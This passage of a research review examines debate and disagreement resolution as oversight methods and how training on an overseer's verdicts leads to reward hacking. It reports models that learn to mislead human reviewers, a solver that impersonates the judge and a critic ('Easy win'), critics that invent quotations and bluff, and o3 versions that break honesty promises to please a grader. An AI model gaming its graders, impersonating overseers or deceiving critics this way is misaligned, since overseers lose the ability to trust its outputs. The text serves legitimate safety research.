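| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
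| Separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Choosing between the models' answers at random would give 50% accuracy, so debate gave these judges nothing useful beyond the two answers. They did better when each model wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. The judges still had plenty to read, so the adversarial exchange, rather than the amount of text, apparently lowered their accuracy.

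Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. But it did worse than separate arguments for the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair, and on average it did slightly worse than always taking the better model's answer. Only the GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 pair was more accurate after talking than its better model was alone.

The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of its verdicts therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agreed answers were correct. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge had almost no chance of noticing.

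Such traps were common on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4 was initially right on 63.6% of the selected questions and GPT-4o on the rest. After the models talked, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. In most cases, the model that had been right at first either gave up its answer or failed to convince the judge.

Stronger judges did roughly three to four points better with debate than with disagreement resolution. Presumably they could use the arguments to decide for themselves, which an early agreement would have prevented. Disagreement resolution also assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit it, as it could exploit debate.

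An overseer could keep some protection by recording both models' first answers and looking more closely wherever one of them changed its answer. Testing this would also require questions that both models initially get wrong, which this experiment left out.

### What the extra rounds added

The first seven rows below come from studies that changed the length of the exchange or removed part of it. The other rows compare the results with verdicts from before the exchange or with results from a different kind of exchange.

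| Study | Overseer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | One or two turns of debate | No significant gain from either |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models, hidden story | More rounds of debate | No gain |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models, nine tasks | Three rounds or one | No significant difference |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models, code and puzzles | With or without rebuttals | No measurable difference |
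| *MADRAG* | AI model, essay grading | Two rounds or one | Much worse with two |
| *More Rounds, More Noise* | AI model, planted errors | Several turns of review or one | No improvement |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | AI model, during training | Three speeches or two | Better only with a weakened judge |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Before and after three rounds of debate | 63.2% to 70.1% |
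| Carro and colleagues | People | Before and after three rounds of debate | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Jones and colleagues | People who were right at first | Conversation or one-line hint | 42% or 17% gave up the right answer |
| Noorani and colleagues | People | Two rounds, with or without the truth among the AI's suggestions | Many more corrections with it, many more corruptions without it |
| Jiang and colleagues | Small AI models | Up to five turns of disagreement resolution or separate arguments | 62.1% or 57.0% |

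## When the overseer's verdict trains the model

The experiments so far mostly kept the models fixed, so a bad verdict affected only that case. But developers also use verdicts as rewards. The model answers a question, an overseer or a stand-in scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is also a repeated exchange, but it is much slower, and usually only the model changes.

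If the overseer keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn to exploit it. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model in training raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a boat in a video game that earned its points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly.

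Suppose an overseer approves 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, but 95% of incorrect ones that come with a certain misleading explanation. This weakness hardly matters in a single conversation, because an ordinary model rarely gives that explanation. It matters a great deal over thousands of training steps, because an incorrect program with that explanation gets more reward on average than anything else the model can write, including a correct program.

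### Programs that pass the reviewer's tests

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

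Asking people for a verdict at every training step would have cost too much, so the reward approximated their approval. For questions about stories, the reward came from models trained on people's earlier ratings of either answers to such questions or chatbot replies in general. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

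| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. They were also harder to read, so students depended more on testing.

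Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious faults in the story experiments. The training software cut each story off so early that, in roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't recognise the right answer. Under these conditions, the model being trained had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

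Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general ratings. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, although accuracy then hardly rose above chance. The original result therefore also depended on something besides the missing text. They did not repeat the human judging. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic, because popular training software often truncates text and people in a hurry can't check a long article either.

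The story results are therefore better evidence about overseers who can't see what an answer depends on than about training on approval in general. The programming result is closer to the code reviewer's situation and has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run that experiment.

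### A critic that learns alongside the model

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method from the start. A model would play both sides against itself, so that each side faced a stronger opponent as it improved. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests whether this keeps a model from learning its judge's errors. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model gives the verdicts.)

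The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training. It voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

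They compared three formats:

- The judge reads only the solution.
- The judge reads the solution and a critique. The same model writes both, and as critic it earns the share of votes *against* the solution.
- The judge also reads a rebuttal, in which the solver answers the critique.

In a separate run, the model received rewards directly for correct answers, which shows roughly how much it could have learned from a perfect judge.

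Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth. But a two-point advantage is small, and the paper's estimate that it is 99.9% likely to be real is overconfident, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

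The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, but fell without one even as the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, and so can't tell when to stop.

This is also why the judge's reliability over the course of training matters more than the best score along the way. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.58. Later the model writes more persuasively, and the judge approves 73 of the right solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. The model still gets 75 right, but approvals have risen from 80 to 95 and the coefficient has fallen to 0.19. Training on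 such verdicts can still make the model more persuasive, but can't improve its mathematics much.

One of the problems shows what the model learned without a critic. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon if letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The model's solution treated letter 9 as always coming first after lunch, which left only letters 1 to 7 in doubt, and gave the answer as 2⁷, or 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solution then added imaginary reactions from a critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge approved it.

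By the time training was 60% complete, the model impersonated the judge or a critic in this way in almost every solution. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The researchers suggest that reward hacking generalises easily because a trick like this works on any problem, while a piece of mathematics helps only with some. When the model trained with a critic, it still took unjustified shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks.

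Some of the difference may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone could delay reward hacking, though it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak. Simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, reward hacking set in faster, and making the solver number its steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

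The critic could hack the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training probably leads to this unless something restricts the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but can leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

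The critic's default instructions were to confirm right solutions and never mislead the judge, but its reward depended only on votes against the solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. So even a critic that knows the truth may have trouble convincing a weak overseer of it.

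### When a rebuttal helped

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, because one critique already kept the judge reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with a critique and a rebuttal, less time with a critique alone, and the shortest time with only the solution. The model's accuracy was also highest with a critique and a rebuttal and lowest with only the solution.

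With the rebuttal, a model trained by the weakened judge came close to the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with a critique alone. The weakened judge was less reliable throughout, but its reliability declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, which mainly affects how fast the model learns.

In one of these debates, the solver correctly found two numbers *x* and *y*, with *y* three quarters of *x*, for which *xʸ* equals *yˣ*. The critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but didn't identify any mistake. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge approved the solution.

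When the judge was weakened, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's rebuttals came to rely on bold type, capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but admit they had hoped for better behaviour from both speakers.

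All of this concerns mathematics problems with a single right answer. On questions that call for judgment, a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning.

### Two studies with less reliable judges and critics

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but got different results. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The longer of their two formats had a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic. The solver became more accurate in every run, and with this weak judge it did better in debate than without a critic. But in the longer format, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about fifty training steps, as it rejected more and more correct solutions.

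The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it first agreed that the solution seemed right, then declared it wrong in the last speech, when the solver could no longer answer.

A likely reason the solver kept improving under such a judge is that training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so only the differences counted. A judge that accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still five times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the judge made the more damaging mistake of rewarding wrong solutions that used certain tricks.

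Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on its having the last word and earning nothing for honesty. Neither can be the whole explanation, because both were also true of DeepMind's format with a critique and no rebuttal. But DeepMind's critic had a strict word limit and faced a more capable judge, and DeepMind's problems were harder. DeepMind's researchers say that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. Wells and colleagues ran each format once and present their results as an illustration.

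Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, simulated training instead of running it. For each of 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They calculated what would happen if the solver could submit whichever of several solutions the judge liked best. Choosing from more solutions imitates stronger training because it favours whatever the judge approves.

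When the judge saw only solutions, choosing from more of them could make the solver less accurate, most clearly in programming. Adding a critique reduced this problem. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Letting the critic also choose its most effective critique made no clear difference.

In DeepMind's early experiments, by contrast, a critic that never changed was no better than no critic. The difference in methods may explain this. Gould and colleagues could select only from speeches the model already produced, and they did so separately for each problem. A model in training can learn a trick that beats a particular critic and use it across problems, which is a reason to keep training the critic. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such general tricks, and that their judge gave its score without reasoning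 first, unlike the judge developers would probably use.

The theory offers no guarantee here either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of prover–estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Models that side with the grader

Besides learning particular tricks, a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves just like one that shares their aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

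They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might have recognised a test if the information had been in the prompt.

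Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded therefore grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

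The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the parties differed only on style, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the model's preference between them changed much less during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a separate model deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

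These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But they do suggest a problem with relying on long exchanges, because each question the overseer asks gives the model more information about what the overseer will approve. A model that sides with its grader could use this information to shape its later answers, and would then look most trustworthy on the points the overseer checks most carefully.

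Debate training makes it harder to win approval with a wrong answer, but it still trains the model to win approval. DeepMind's researchers found that this incentive can override instructions to deceive or to be honest. When they told the solver to deceive the judge with wrong answers, it gradually stopped following the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to get the reward. The critic stopped following its instruction to be honest for much the same reason.

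### Why an answer that changes no verdict might still matter

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates between fixed models, almost every verdict stayed the same. But in DeepMind's training runs, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge. A possible explanation is that a model learns to say different things when its opponent can answer. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

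Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct programs, but only 60% when a critic invents a bug and nobody replies. If the solver can reply, the judge approves 85%. Inventing a bug thus lowers approval by 30 percentage points without a rebuttal, but only 5 with one. Training with rebuttals therefore rewards the critic much less for inventing bugs, and it might mostly stop. If someone then removed the rebuttals and kept the models fixed, few verdicts would change, because few false accusations would remain. If training continued without rebuttals, the false accusations could return.

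There is some evidence that opponents have this effect on solvers. DeepMind's solver didn't learn to impersonate the judge when a critic could respond. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about stories. Explicit refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge's decisions, but the models used more evidence from the text as training went on. The paper suggests that facing an opponent during training discouraged the models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

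The evidence for rebuttals is less favourable. With DeepMind's weakened judge, the critic behaved much the same whether or not the solver could reply, and kept making things up. The rebuttal seems to have helped mainly by directing the judge back to the mathematics, which improved its verdicts. The critic may still have earned enough reward from bluffing to keep doing it, or rebuttals may be a weak deterrent.

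An experiment could separate these explanations by having the judge vote twice on each debate, once before reading the rebuttal and once after. The solver's reward would always depend on the later vote. The critic's reward would depend on the later vote in one training run and on the earlier vote in a second, so in the second run the critic would lose nothing when a rebuttal exposed a bluff. If rebuttals work by deterring bluffs, the critic should make more false accusations in the second run, and the judge should become unreliable sooner. If they work only by informing the judge, the two runs should turn out about the same.

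A simpler test would be to train one model with rebuttals and another without, then have the same judge assess both models' solutions and critiques without rebuttals. The judge would see the same number of speeches from each model, so any advantage for the first would have to come from what it had learned to write.
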